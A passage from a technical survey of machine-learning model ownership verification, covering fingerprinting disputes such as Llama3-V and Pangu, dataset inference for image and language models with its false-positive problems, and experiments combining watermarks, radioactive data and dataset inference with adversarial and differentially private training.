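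LeaFBench counts a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the source model's weights. Under this definition, PDF and HuRef, which both test weights, scored a perfect 1.000 on distillation. DeepSeek made one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B further on answers from its own R1 model. LeaFBench treats this model as a derivative of Qwen, and both tests correctly recognise it as one. The benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could trace the model back to R1.

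In the 2026 accusations, Claude is in R1's position. A perfect score on LeaFBench's distilled models is therefore no evidence that a fingerprint could show that a company trained on Claude's answers. TOPF's evaluation doesn't test this either, because its suspect models were all modified or redeployed versions of the source. For image classifiers, AnaFP's 0.756 on distilled copies suggests that a fingerprint can carry over but will often be too weak to support an accusation.

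### Llama3-V: an odd skill and an apology

The Llama3-V case shows that a very specific fingerprint can be persuasive. The developers, who included two Stanford undergraduates, announced the model on 29 May 2024. On 2 June the Chinese company ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V, like its own MiniCPM model, could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts from before 221 BC, according to China Daily (2024). Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the MiniCPM team at Tsinghua University, said the team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had never published the data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM, Liu said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

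An independent developer could hardly have acquired that skill, and the shared mistakes make coincidence even less likely. But the skill alone doesn't prove that Llama3-V was copied directly, because a developer could also have trained a new model on MiniCPM's readings of the slips. Other evidence pointed to direct copying. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that their weights differed by what looked like random noise with an average near zero. If that is right, somebody probably copied the weights and added the noise.

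The two undergraduates apologised on X on 3 June, admitting that they had failed to credit the Chinese researchers (Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024)) and had not properly checked that the work was new (post quoted in Zhu and Zhao (2024)). Shao, Li and colleagues count the case as a success for fingerprinting, but because the developers conceded, nobody had to decide how many matching mistakes were enough.

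### Pangu and Qwen: a correlation and a denial

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub, which suggested that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to Zhang (2025), the paper used the method that LeaFBench calls PDF and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

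Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that the model was not made by further training another manufacturer's model and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025)). It also said that its developers had followed the relevant standards when referring to other companies' open-source code (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

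The copyright notice is weak evidence about the weights, because developers often reuse open-source code for running a model and then train the model themselves. The correlation of 0.927 is more relevant, but it isn't the probability that one model was derived from the other. If the spread of the weights varies with depth in a similar way in most language models, independently trained models will have high correlations too. A judge would need to see the correlations for many pairs of independently trained models, especially recent ones of similar design.

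PDF found 99% of the derived models in LeaFBench, which gives the accusation some support. But LeaFBench's models have at most 14 billion weights, and none of its 13 techniques turns an ordinary model into a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Huawei would have had to do something like this. Shao, Li and colleagues also cite a second weight comparison, MDIR, as evidence that a well-known mixture-of-experts model may come from Qwen-2.5. They don't name the model, but they cite HonestAGI's paper for the same point. MDIR produces a p-value, so it may be better evidence than a correlation.

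The correlation between Huawei's model and Qwen justified asking Huawei for training records, such as early saved versions of its model, but it didn't settle whether Huawei had copied Qwen. Nobody seems to have asked a judge whom both companies accepted to decide.

### What an owner gives up instead of accuracy

An owner has little control over how strong a fingerprint's evidence will be, whereas an owner who uses a watermark can add more triggers and calculate how likely a match by chance is. More pictures or prompts strengthen a fingerprint only if training happened to leave enough differences between the model and independently trained models, and trying to get a stronger signal usually makes false positives more likely.

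The owner also needs independent models to measure those false positives. Training 18 small image classifiers takes some effort, but training 18 frontier language models is infeasible, so the judge has to rely on public models. These are few and often share training data, and some may derive from each other. A false-positive rate measured on them may not hold for a new model from a company that publishes nothing.

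A fingerprint also cannot identify who leaked the model, because it is the same in every customer's copy. An owner can trace a leak by putting a different watermark in each copy. Finally, the most reliable fingerprints for language models require the suspect model's weights. They work well for a dispute like Pangu's, where anyone could download both models, but an owner who suspects a closed service has only the weaker black-box tests unless a court orders the company to hand over its weights.

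## Dataset inference: testing for knowledge of private training data

Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model contains knowledge of the owner's private training data. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) argue in *Dataset Inference* that every stolen model contains some of this knowledge, whether the thief took the data, the weights or only the model's answers. This knowledge is harder for a thief to avoid copying than the model's mistakes, which some other fingerprints depend on. Like other fingerprints, the method does not reduce the model's accuracy and needs no preparation before the theft.

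### From distances to a verdict

Suppose a classifier's training set contains a photograph of a cat. Each training step on that photograph adjusts the weights so that "cat" outscores the other classes by a little more, and it then takes a larger change to the pixels to change the prediction to "dog". A new photograph of a cat has not influenced the weights, so it tends to lie closer to the decision boundary.

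With black-box access, the owner estimates this distance with Blind Walk, which needs only the suspect model's labels. The owner picks a random direction, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes, and keeps adding it to the picture until the model changes its label. Repeating this for 30 random directions gives 30 distances per picture. With white-box access, the owner can instead use the model's gradients to find the smallest change that makes the model assign the picture to each of the other classes.

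The owner then trains a scorer, a small neural network that turns the 30 distances into one number. To train it, they measure distances on their own model for private training pictures and for public pictures the model has never seen. The scorer learns to give low scores to private pictures and high scores to public ones.

To test a suspect, the judge measures the distances in the suspect model for k private and k public pictures, scores them all, and compares the two averages with a t-test:

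t = (average public score − average private score) / (s · √(2/k)),

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores within each group. If the averages differ by 1 and the spread is also 1, ten pictures of each kind give a p-value of about 0.02, and fifty of each give about one in a million. A low p-value means "stolen". A high one means only that the test is inconclusive, so the test can never clear a suspect.

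### Why averaging works where single guesses fail

Maini and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to show why membership inference can fail on a single record while dataset inference succeeds. Each input has some features that reveal its class and D features of pure noise, each with variance σ². After one pass through m training examples, the classifier has absorbed a little of the noise in each of them. Its average margin, a measure of distance from the decision boundary, is then larger for training examples than for new ones by

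Dσ².

But the margins of single examples have a standard deviation of about √(mD) · σ², which is usually much larger than the difference between the averages. With D = 900 and m = 50,000, the difference is only 13% of the standard deviation, so someone who guesses whether one example was in the training data will be right about 53% of the time.

Averaging over k examples divides the spread by √k and leaves the difference unchanged. If the owner averages over all 50,000 private examples, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 10^−26. A larger training set makes single guesses harder, but it also gives the owner more examples to average, so it doesn't weaken the test as long as the owner uses all of them.

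### The original results

In practice, Maini and colleagues used far fewer. The table shows their p-values with ten private pictures. All except the independent model's are rounded to powers of ten.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-100, white-box | CIFAR-100, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10^−4 | 10^−42 | 10^−16 | 10^−44 |
| Copy trained further | 10^−5 | 10^−27 | 10^−7 | 10^−10 |
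| New design, trained on the stolen data | 10^−4 | 10^−10 | 10^−6 | 10^−14 |
| Distilled using the stolen data | 10^−4 | 10^−5 | 10^−2 | 10^−5 |
| Distilled using synthetic pictures | 10^−2 | 10^−2 | 10^−2 | 10^−2 |
| Extracted from probabilities | 10^−3 | 10^−4 | 10^−2 | 10^−1 |
| Extracted from labels only | 10^−3 | 10^−4 | 10^−2 | 10^−1 |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

The black-box test, Blind Walk, often did better than the white-box gradient method, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest that this is because Blind Walk measures the typical distance in many directions, while the gradient method searches for the single worst direction and is prone to numerical errors. Extracted copies were hard to detect on CIFAR-100, but using more pictures helped. Against most kinds of theft, fewer than 50 private pictures were enough for a p-value below 0.01.

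These results made dataset inference look better than most alternatives. It recognised extracted copies, which often lose a backdoor watermark. The evidence that innocent developers would not be falsely accused was weaker, because it came from only one kind of independent model (the last row of the table).

### An innocent model that failed the test

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in that comparison. For CIFAR-10, the private data was the collection's 50,000 training pictures and the public data was its 10,000 test pictures. The scorer and the independent model both learned from the test pictures. Training on the public pictures pushes them away from the independent model's decision boundary, so the private pictures look unfamiliar by comparison and the test does not flag the model. A real competitor would normally have trained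 on neither set. The black-box test for radioactive data had a similar problem, because its unmarked models had trained on the clean originals.

Szyller and colleagues therefore split the 50,000 training pictures at random into two halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent developer's model on the other, and still used the test pictures as the public data. They did the same with CIFAR-100, repeated the experiment five times, and used ten private pictures in the black-box test.

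| Model tested | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% | 10^−18 | 65% | 10^−30 |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 87% | 10^−8 | 66% | 10^−2 |
| Independent, trained on the public pictures | 64% | 0.46 | 51% | 0.67 |

A judge relying on the CIFAR-10 result would have confidently ruled against an innocent developer. The same weakness explains the reversed thresholds for dataset inference in Liu and colleagues' study of false claims.

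Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes. They suspected that the scorer had adapted too closely to the public pictures, so they added some of the innocent developer's pictures to its training data. The innocent model's p-value fell to 10^−11, which is worse. They then tried a scorer with four layers instead of two, and the p-value was 10^−7, hardly better than before.

A stricter threshold would work for exact copies, since the owner's own model still got a much lower p-value than the innocent one, but probably not for extracted copies. The average public score exceeded the average private score by 1.14 for the innocent CIFAR-10 model. In the original experiments, the difference was only about 1.0 for extracted copies and 0.78 for a distilled one. The two papers trained their models on different amounts of data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that any threshold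 lenient enough to catch extraction would also implicate innocent developers.

### How many private examples the owner would have to reveal

Szyller and colleagues also calculated how often the linear classifier leads to a false positive when the owner reveals only k of the m private examples:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. Take D = 10 and m = 50,000. If the owner reveals 50 examples, the expression in brackets is 0.035 and the false-positive rate is 0.49, about as bad as tossing a coin. With 10,000 examples the rate is 0.31, and even with all 50,000 it is 0.13.

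When k equals m, the formula gives the same error rate as the original proof, so the error rate of 10^−26 applies only to an owner who uses the whole private training set. With the original paper's D = 900 but only 50 examples revealed, the false-positive rate would be 0.37.

The formula depends on strong assumptions, including a linear classifier that sees each example once. The choice of D = 10 comes from a setting in which the informative features are weak, so too many noise features would ruin the classifier. In that setting, accuracy can reach 99.9% with D = 10 but at most 62% with D = 1,000. If the informative features were stronger, the classifier could still work with more noise features, and the false-positive rate would be lower.

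The formula also assumes a threshold halfway between the averages expected for stolen and independent models, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A court would want a higher threshold, so the formula doesn't mean that half of all innocent developers would lose their cases. But with D = 10 and 50 examples, a judge who limited false positives to 1% would catch only about 1.2% of stolen models. For this classifier, 50 examples therefore contain almost no evidence either way.

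Real networks must memorise much more than this classifier does, because ten pictures could not otherwise have produced a p-value of 10^−42. The formula also does not explain the false positives in the experiment. It implies that revealing more examples makes the test more reliable, but when Szyller and colleagues increased the number of private pictures to 100, the evidence against the innocent model became stronger.

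This suggests a systematic difference between the two sets of pictures. The innocent model was trained on neither the owner's half nor the public test pictures, so if the two sets were alike, it should have responded to them similarly on average. Szyller and colleagues explain the result differently, and prove a theorem that networks trained on similar data have similar margins. But similarity between two models doesn't explain why one of them would respond differently to two sets it wasn't trained on. Perhaps the two halves of the training collection share near-duplicates, or the software prepares training and test pictures differently. Whatever the cause, an owner can't fix the problem by revealing more data.

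### Similar misjudgements in other experiments

In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) also split CIFAR-10's training pictures in half, but gave the two developers different network designs. Dataset inference still flagged each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10^−7 and 10^−5. Adding random noise to one developer's pictures raised that model's p-value only to 10^−4.

In a larger comparison, they also tested the white-box version, which Szyller and colleagues had left out. It gave an independent CIFAR-10 model a p-value of 10^−31 and six kinds of stolen model p-values between 10^−5 and 10^−2, so the evidence of theft was stronger for the independent model than for any stolen one. The black-box version gave the independent model a p-value of 10^−38 and missed a distilled copy, which got 0.32. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, both versions again flagged the independent model.

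Li and colleagues' results agree with Szyller and colleagues', although Li and colleagues were promoting their own method. It trains the model on a feature that other developers' data is unlikely to contain. The owner redraws 10% of the training pictures in the style of an oil painting, keeps the correct labels, and checks whether the suspect model has learned anything about that style. Independent models had p-values of 0.97 or more. However, the method loses two of dataset inference's main advantages, because the owner has to prepare the pictures before training and accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell from 82.4% to 80.4%.

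Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference suits only owners whose data is clearly unlike anyone else's. That is hard to guarantee even for private data. Two banks might buy synthetic customer records from the same vendor, or two companies might collect data on the same narrow subject, and the test could then flag an independently trained model as stolen. A thief can also make the test miss a stolen model by using adversarial training, which changes the distances that the test measures.

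### Dataset inference for language models

A language model may be trained on a passage only once among trillions of tokens, so it usually retains little trace of any single passage. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows that some earlier claims of success at detecting single passages were mistaken. It examines Min-K% Prob, which scores a passage by the tokens the model rates least likely, on the theory that a passage seen in training contains fewer very unlikely tokens. The method distinguished training passages from others with an AUC of about 0.7 on a standard test set of Wikipedia passages, but all the training passages in that set dated from before 2023 and all the others from later.

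Maini, Jia and colleagues replaced the older passages with others from the same period that the model had never seen. The AUC was still 0.7, so the method had detected the age of the text. When they compared training passages with unseen passages from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

Their own test combines many weak signals over many passages. A novelist, for example, gives the judge a set of published passages that the suspect may have used and a set of unpublished ones of the same kind that the suspect cannot have seen. The judge splits each set into two parts, A and B, and computes 52 signals for every passage. Some signals measure how well the model predicts the passage. Others measure how much worse the prediction gets when the judge adds typing errors or swaps in synonyms, or compare the prediction with another model's.

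Different signals work for different kinds of text. The judge therefore uses the A parts to find the weighted sum of signals that best separates published from unpublished passages. The judge then applies the same weights to the B parts and runs a t-test on the results. This procedure is repeated with ten random divisions, and the judge combines the ten p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

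A combined p-value below 0.1 counts as detection. This is stricter than requiring a single p-value below 0.1, because all ten p-values have to be below 0.1 and typically have to be around 0.01.

Maini, Jia and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection with separate parts for sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. With 1,000 passages, the test detected training on all 20 parts they examined, often with p-values below 10^−30. It gave no false positives when they compared two sets of unseen passages. Larger models were easier to test, probably because they memorise more.

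These conditions were nearly ideal because the Pile's makers had set aside unseen passages from every source, and the researchers could read the exact probability the model assigned to each token, which a closed service may not reveal.

### The shortage of matching unseen text

Few authors have unpublished text that matches their published work. Maini, Jia and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts. But rejected drafts may be less polished than published work, and a model may predict polished prose more easily than rough prose even if it was trained on neither. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adds that the source of a dataset may no longer exist, so no more data can be collected from it.

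Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, show that even a small mismatch can invalidate the test. They collected 1,400 blog posts by one author on related topics, shuffled them, and trained a Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then ran the test on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts for comparison. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the tested posts, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more.

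The two sets were so similar that a classifier trained to distinguish them had an AUC of only 52% to 59%. The problem is probably that the t-test treats every passage as independent evidence, although passages from the same post share a subject and vocabulary. A thousand passages from 40 posts contain much less information than a thousand passages from a thousand posts. A dishonest author could exploit this weakness by deliberately supplying comparison text that differs from the published work.

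Zhao and colleagues avoid the need for unpublished text by generating a substitute. They cut the author's work into short pieces and train a language model on some of them. Given the beginning of each remaining piece, the model writes a new ending. The judge compares the author's real endings with the synthetic ones. GPT-4 paraphrases of the author's work didn't work as a substitute because a classifier could recognise them with an AUC of 99%, compared with 52% for the new endings.

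The remaining difference is enough to cause false positives, so the judge trains two more classifiers to separate real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership signals. If the second classifier does significantly better, the suspect model was probably trained on the real text.

This gave the right answer for the blog and for 16 parts of the Pile, with a p-value limit of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues write that the p-values for unseen text were all above 0.1, but their results include four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would have been false positives under the 2024 test's limit of 0.1.

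### How the language-model tests did in 2026

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions and a third method, CoDeC, on 25 models. The tests checked whether developers had trained the models on benchmarks, the question sets used to compare models. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct.

The 2024 test did well where matching text was available. On four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia model, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and its only errors were failures to detect training on ordinary web pages. It did much worse on OLMo 2, whose developers describe its training data in detail. That model had trained on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or the reading test DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen text. At all three model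 sizes, dataset inference correctly detected training on the GSM8K questions but also wrongly indicated training on the other two sets.

The correct result for GSM8K is weak evidence that the test works, because it gave the same result for practice questions that the model had never seen. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that practice and test questions may differ in difficulty or style.

The test also missed data that models had trained on. It detected one set of medical exam questions in none of the seven medical models that had trained on it, and it missed another set in three of the seven. In Polish models, it often missed the examples that developers had used to teach them to follow instructions. It also gave false positives for five base models, whose developers used the data only at a later stage.

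Synthetic text didn't solve the problem for small datasets. With only 2,000 documents per source, the generator produced endings that a classifier could easily recognise, and the test was right in 12 of 32 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues got 23 right when they used the synthetic text that Zhao and colleagues had released, which was made with far more data. All nine errors were missed detections. Eight concerned web pages and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where Zhao and colleagues had reported clear detections with a Pythia model of similar size. A judge would want this difference explained before relying on the method.

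*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the text a model writes, not its token probabilities. The test relies on models forgetting earlier training data. With 1,000 examples and a threshold of 0.1, it produced no false positives on parts of the Pile, but it missed some data that had been used in training, especially with smaller models. A different way of comparing the outputs found more of the training data but also produced a false positive on two of the models.

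### Matching text for a distillation claim

The owner of a language model can create a matching set of private text more easily than a novelist can. If Anthropic kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, it could ask the same version of Claude the same questions again and keep the new answers private. The two sets of answers should then differ only by chance. If a suspect model predicts the delivered answers significantly better than the private ones, it has probably trained on the delivered answers.

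Anthropic would need token probabilities from the suspect model, but anyone can compute those for a model with public weights. It would also have to rule out other ways the delivered answers could have reached the suspect model, such as a customer posting them online. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

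## Combining ownership verification with adversarial training and private training

Most of the figures so far come from models with no other protection. But a company that sells a road-sign classifier may also need adversarial training, and a hospital may have to train its model privately. Szyller and Asokan paired a watermark, radioactive data and dataset inference with each of these two defences and found conflicts in three of the six pairs.

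### How the experiments defined a conflict

Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 models on three datasets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used a four-layer network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and trained every combination ten times.

The watermark consisted of 100 triggers with random labels. The digit classifier's triggers were pictures of clothing, the clothing classifier's were digits, and the CIFAR-10 classifier's were traffic signs. For radioactive data, they marked 10% of the training pictures and used the black-box test, which measures how much lower the model's loss is on marked pictures than on the clean originals. They ran dataset inference with Blind Walk.

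Adversarial training replaced every training picture with a version altered to fool the model. Each pixel could change by up to 10/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10, and by up to a quarter of the range for pictures of digits and clothing. Private training used DP-SGD with ε = 3.

They compared each combination with models that had only one of the two protections. They called it a conflict if any of these things happened:

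- ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points;
- the share of triggers matched fell by more than 30 points;
- the loss gap for radioactive data fell below 0.01;
- the p-value for dataset inference rose above 0.001.

These limits are generous, since a nine-point loss of accuracy would fall within them. Szyller and Asokan note that the right limits depend on the application.

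The table shows the averages. The "signal" is the share of triggers matched for the watermark, the loss gap for radioactive data, and the p-value for dataset inference.

| Method and pictures | Signal alone | Signal with adversarial training | Robust accuracy without → with the method | Signal with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, digits | 97% | 99% | 95% → 88% | 36% |
| Watermark, clothing | 99% | 99% | 69% → 51% | 30% |
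| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 97% | 82% → 65% | 12% |
| Radioactive data, digits | 0.284 | 0.001 | 95% → 95% | 0.091 |
| Radioactive data, clothing | 0.191 | 0.000 | 69% → 69% | 0.11 |
| Radioactive data, CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.003 | 82% → 81% | 0.19 |
| Dataset inference, all three | below 10^−30 | below 10^−30 | no change | below 10^−30 |

### Triggers survive adversarial training but weaken it

Szyller and Asokan expected adversarial training to interfere with the triggers, but the models still matched nearly all of them. Adversarial training alters the pictures but doesn't limit how much the network can learn from any one picture, so the network can still memorise 100 unusual examples.

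On CIFAR-10, adding the watermark weakened the defence, reducing the adversarially trained model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 82% to 65%. An accuracy of 82% is surprisingly high for such a small network, so a stronger attack would probably lower both figures.

Ordinary accuracy also fell. On CIFAR-10 it was 92% with no protection, 88% with adversarial training, 82% with the watermark and 78% with both. For CIFAR-10 and clothing, the statistical test could not show that the combined loss stayed within ten points, but it could for 11 points, so Szyller and Asokan decided not to count the loss as a conflict. An owner who expected the 88% from adversarial training alone might well consider a drop to 78% a conflict.

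The fall in robust accuracy is puzzling because traffic signs look nothing like the cats and lorries in CIFAR-10. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network nevertheless represents the triggers and the ordinary pictures similarly. A traffic sign with the random label "frog" would then create a small region of "frog" answers close to ordinary pictures, and an attacker would need only a slight change to push a picture into it. *Elevating Defenses* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2023) suggests that memorising the triggers shifts the decision boundary slightly, which hardly affects ordinary pictures but helps an attacker searching for the weakest spot.

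Neither paper tests its explanation directly. Both explanations fit Szyller and Asokan's further finding that robust accuracy rose when they cut the number of triggers from 100 to 25, although watermarking and adversarial training still conflicted on the clothing dataset and CIFAR-10. Using fewer triggers also raised the probability of a chance match on CIFAR-10 from about 10^−92 to 10^−18, which they consider a significant loss of confidence. A judge would not need a probability as low as 10^−92, so the more serious drawback of a small trigger set is that fewer triggers will still work after a thief damages the watermark.

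Weaker adversarial training only partly resolved the conflict. When Szyller and Asokan reduced the largest pixel change used in training from 0.25 to 0.1, the conflict disappeared for the clothing images but remained for CIFAR-10. The clothing model then had little protection against larger changes.

They also tried to keep the two tasks apart by training adversarially on the ordinary pictures and normally on the triggers, with a different optimiser (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights) for each. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, while trigger matches fell from 97% to 90%. On clothing, robust accuracy stayed at 51%. This is probably because both optimisers change the same weights, and the finished network still has to give random labels to the triggers. If those labels are what helps the attacker, how the network learned them makes little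 difference.

### Triggers that resemble adversarial examples

Changing the triggers worked better. Thakkar and colleagues first reproduced the conflict with ordinary triggers, which lowered robust accuracy from 92.8% to 88.4% on digits and from 71.0% to 57.8% on clothing. They then made triggers by altering training pictures more than adversarial training does. For clothing, adversarial training changed pixels by up to 0.15, and the triggers changed them by up to 0.3.

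These triggers resemble the altered pictures that the model already trains on, so learning them should disturb the decision boundary less. They also lie beyond the range of changes the model has learned to resist, which should let the owner tell a watermarked model from one that is merely robust. Robust accuracy was 92.0% on digits and 65.8% on clothing. The clothing model still lost five points, which is within Szyller and Asokan's limit.

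Extracted copies also retained more of the new triggers. Copies made from the model's labels alone matched 54% of the new triggers for digits and 56% for clothing, compared with 6% and 8% of the ordinary triggers.

The risk is more false positives. Thakkar and colleagues cite a warning by Namba and Sakuma that a test based on adversarial examples may identify unmarked models as watermarked. As with fingerprints made from adversarial examples, the threshold would have to come from real independent models, including some trained adversarially.

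### Adversarial training removes the radioactive signal

Combining adversarial training with radioactive data preserved robustness but erased the ownership signal. Robust accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original level, while the loss gap fell to 0.003 or less on all three datasets. This answers the question Tekgul and Asokan left open, at least for the black-box test.

Szyller and Asokan explain that radioactive marks are similar to adversarial alterations. Adversarial training replaces every picture, including the marked ones, with a newly altered version, so the model never trains on the marked pictures as the owner made them.

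This can't be the whole explanation, because leaving the marked pictures unaltered and training on them with a separate optimiser raised the CIFAR-10 gap only from 0.003 to 0.004. A more basic reason is probably that adversarial training teaches a model to treat a picture and slightly altered versions of it alike. The clean and marked versions of a picture differ only by small pixel changes, so a robust model should have nearly the same loss on both, whichever one it trained on.

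Marking more of the pictures, 20% or 35%, didn't help either. The gap stayed close to zero and ordinary accuracy fell. Szyller and Asokan did not try the white-box test, which looks for the secret direction in the weights instead of comparing the two versions of a picture. It might work better on a robust model.

A developer can therefore remove the mark without meaning to. Szyller and Asokan imagine a company that buys marked data, hires a service to train its model, and wants the model to resist adversarial examples. If the service adds a watermark, the company gets a less robust model than it expected, and the data seller can no longer trace the data. They recommend that sellers and training services warn customers about such conflicts. But a seller who gives this warning also tells dishonest customers how to remove the mark.

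### Private training leaves some triggers behind

DP-SGD weakens a watermark because it limits how much each training example can change the weights. A traffic sign labelled "frog" doesn't fit anything else the network has learned, so in ordinary training it causes a large change. Under DP-SGD, 100 such pictures among 50,000 have very little influence. Models trained this way gave the assigned label for 36% of the triggers for digits, 30% for clothing and 12% for CIFAR-10.

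All three falls far exceed the 30-point limit, but a conflict by this measure can still leave the owner with some evidence. Szyller and Asokan did not apply the binomial test to these results. With 100 triggers and ten classes, an independent model would match 36 or more about 3 times in a trillion, and 30 or more about 2 times in 100 million. The watermarks for digits and clothing are still strong evidence, even for an owner who has tested a thousand models and so needs 26 matches. An independent model would match 12 or more about 30% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 watermark is worthless as evidence.

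These probabilities are for average results. The clothing models varied by about five matches from run to run, and an independent model would match 25 or more triggers about 13 times in a million. More importantly, the models tested were all the owner's own, before any theft. A copy that a thief had extracted or trained further would probably match fewer triggers.

The CIFAR-10 result is also a poor guide to private models that someone might want to steal, because the private classifier was only 38% accurate. Szyller and Asokan chose ResNet-20 because it supports all three ownership methods, and they acknowledge that other private methods are more accurate. One of these, ScatterDP, trains a small classifier on fixed image features. They argue that this classifier would be too small to memorise a watermark, but they did not test it. They also left out pre-training on public data, a common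 way to get an accurate private model, because many industries can't use public data.

Relaxing the privacy guarantee did little to improve the watermark. At all three values of ε that Szyller and Asokan tried, the models matched fewer than half the triggers. Using more triggers raised the match rate by a larger amount, but the watermark still conflicted with private training in every collection.

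Radioactive data remained detectable after private training, with a gap of at least 0.09. The marked pictures make up a tenth of the training set and all shift the network in a few shared directions, so their small contributions add up. The triggers have no shared pattern, so the network must learn each one separately. The gap of 0.19 on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because Szyller and Asokan give no figure for a private model trained on unmarked pictures.

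### Training the triggers outside the private procedure

Separate optimisers helped much more with private training than with adversarial training. Szyller and Asokan used DP-SGD for the ordinary pictures and normal training for the triggers. Trigger matches rose from 36% to 97% for digits, from 30% to 99% for clothing, and from 12% to 67% for CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy compared with the other private models. Szyller and Asokan still count CIFAR-10 as a conflict because 67% is far below the original 97%. However, 67% is more than enough evidence of ownership, since the chance of getting 67 matches by luck is less than 1 in 10^40.

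This worked because the problem in private training was the limit on each picture's influence, which the owner can lift for the triggers alone. With adversarial training, the triggers survived, and their presence caused the problem.

Szyller and Asokan ask whether the resulting model is still private, since DP-SGD is supposed to control every change to the weights. They suggest it may be, because developers already combine normal training on public data with private training on sensitive data, and because the triggers may be irrelevant to privacy.

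The post-processing property of differential privacy strengthens the second reason. Further calculations on a private result can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) rely on this property in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* when they write that any defence applied after private training causes no further privacy loss. A training step that uses only the current weights and some traffic signs doesn't go back to the patients' records, so the patients' guarantee should hold if the owner chose the triggers without using the private data. The guarantee doesn't cover the triggers, so the owner should not use real patients' scans for them.

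### Why dataset inference passed every test

Dataset inference gave a p-value below 10^−30 in every combination. This is plausible for adversarial training because the owner builds the test from their own model. If that model is robust, the scorer learns what distances to expect from such a model for private and public pictures.

The result for private training is much harder to explain. DP-SGD is meant to make a model behave the same way on its training records as on any others, and dataset inference looks for a difference in that behavior. Szyller and Asokan don't explain why dataset inference still works. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the two don't interfere because DP-SGD operates during training and dataset inference afterwards. But a later test can still depend on something that private training has removed.

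The test may instead have detected a systematic difference between the private and public pictures, rather than memorization. Dataset inference also flagged an independent model in Szyller and Asokan's experiments, perhaps for this reason. If the pictures do differ systematically, the test would give a low p-value for a private model however little it had memorized. An independent private model would be a useful control, but the published results don't include one.

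### When the thief trains adversarially

In a later experiment with adversarial training, Szyller and colleagues found that dataset inference failed to identify models trained on stolen data, with p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100.

The two papers differ in which model was adversarially trained. In the earlier one, Szyller and Asokan trained the owner's model adversarially and ran the test on it, without any thief. In the later one, the owner trained normally, and a thief took the owner's private pictures and trained a new model on them adversarially, using the same network design and the same limit of 10/255 on pixel changes. The scorer was trained on the owner's model and did not detect the pattern of distances in the thief's adversarially trained one. The average difference between public and private scores was 1.59 for the owner's CIFAR-10 model and 0.12 for the thief's.

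The thief's model lost accuracy in the process, falling from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. The second loss would deter many thieves. But Szyller and colleagues point to newer kinds of adversarial training that reduce accuracy less, and a thief who wants a robust model anyway loses nothing extra.

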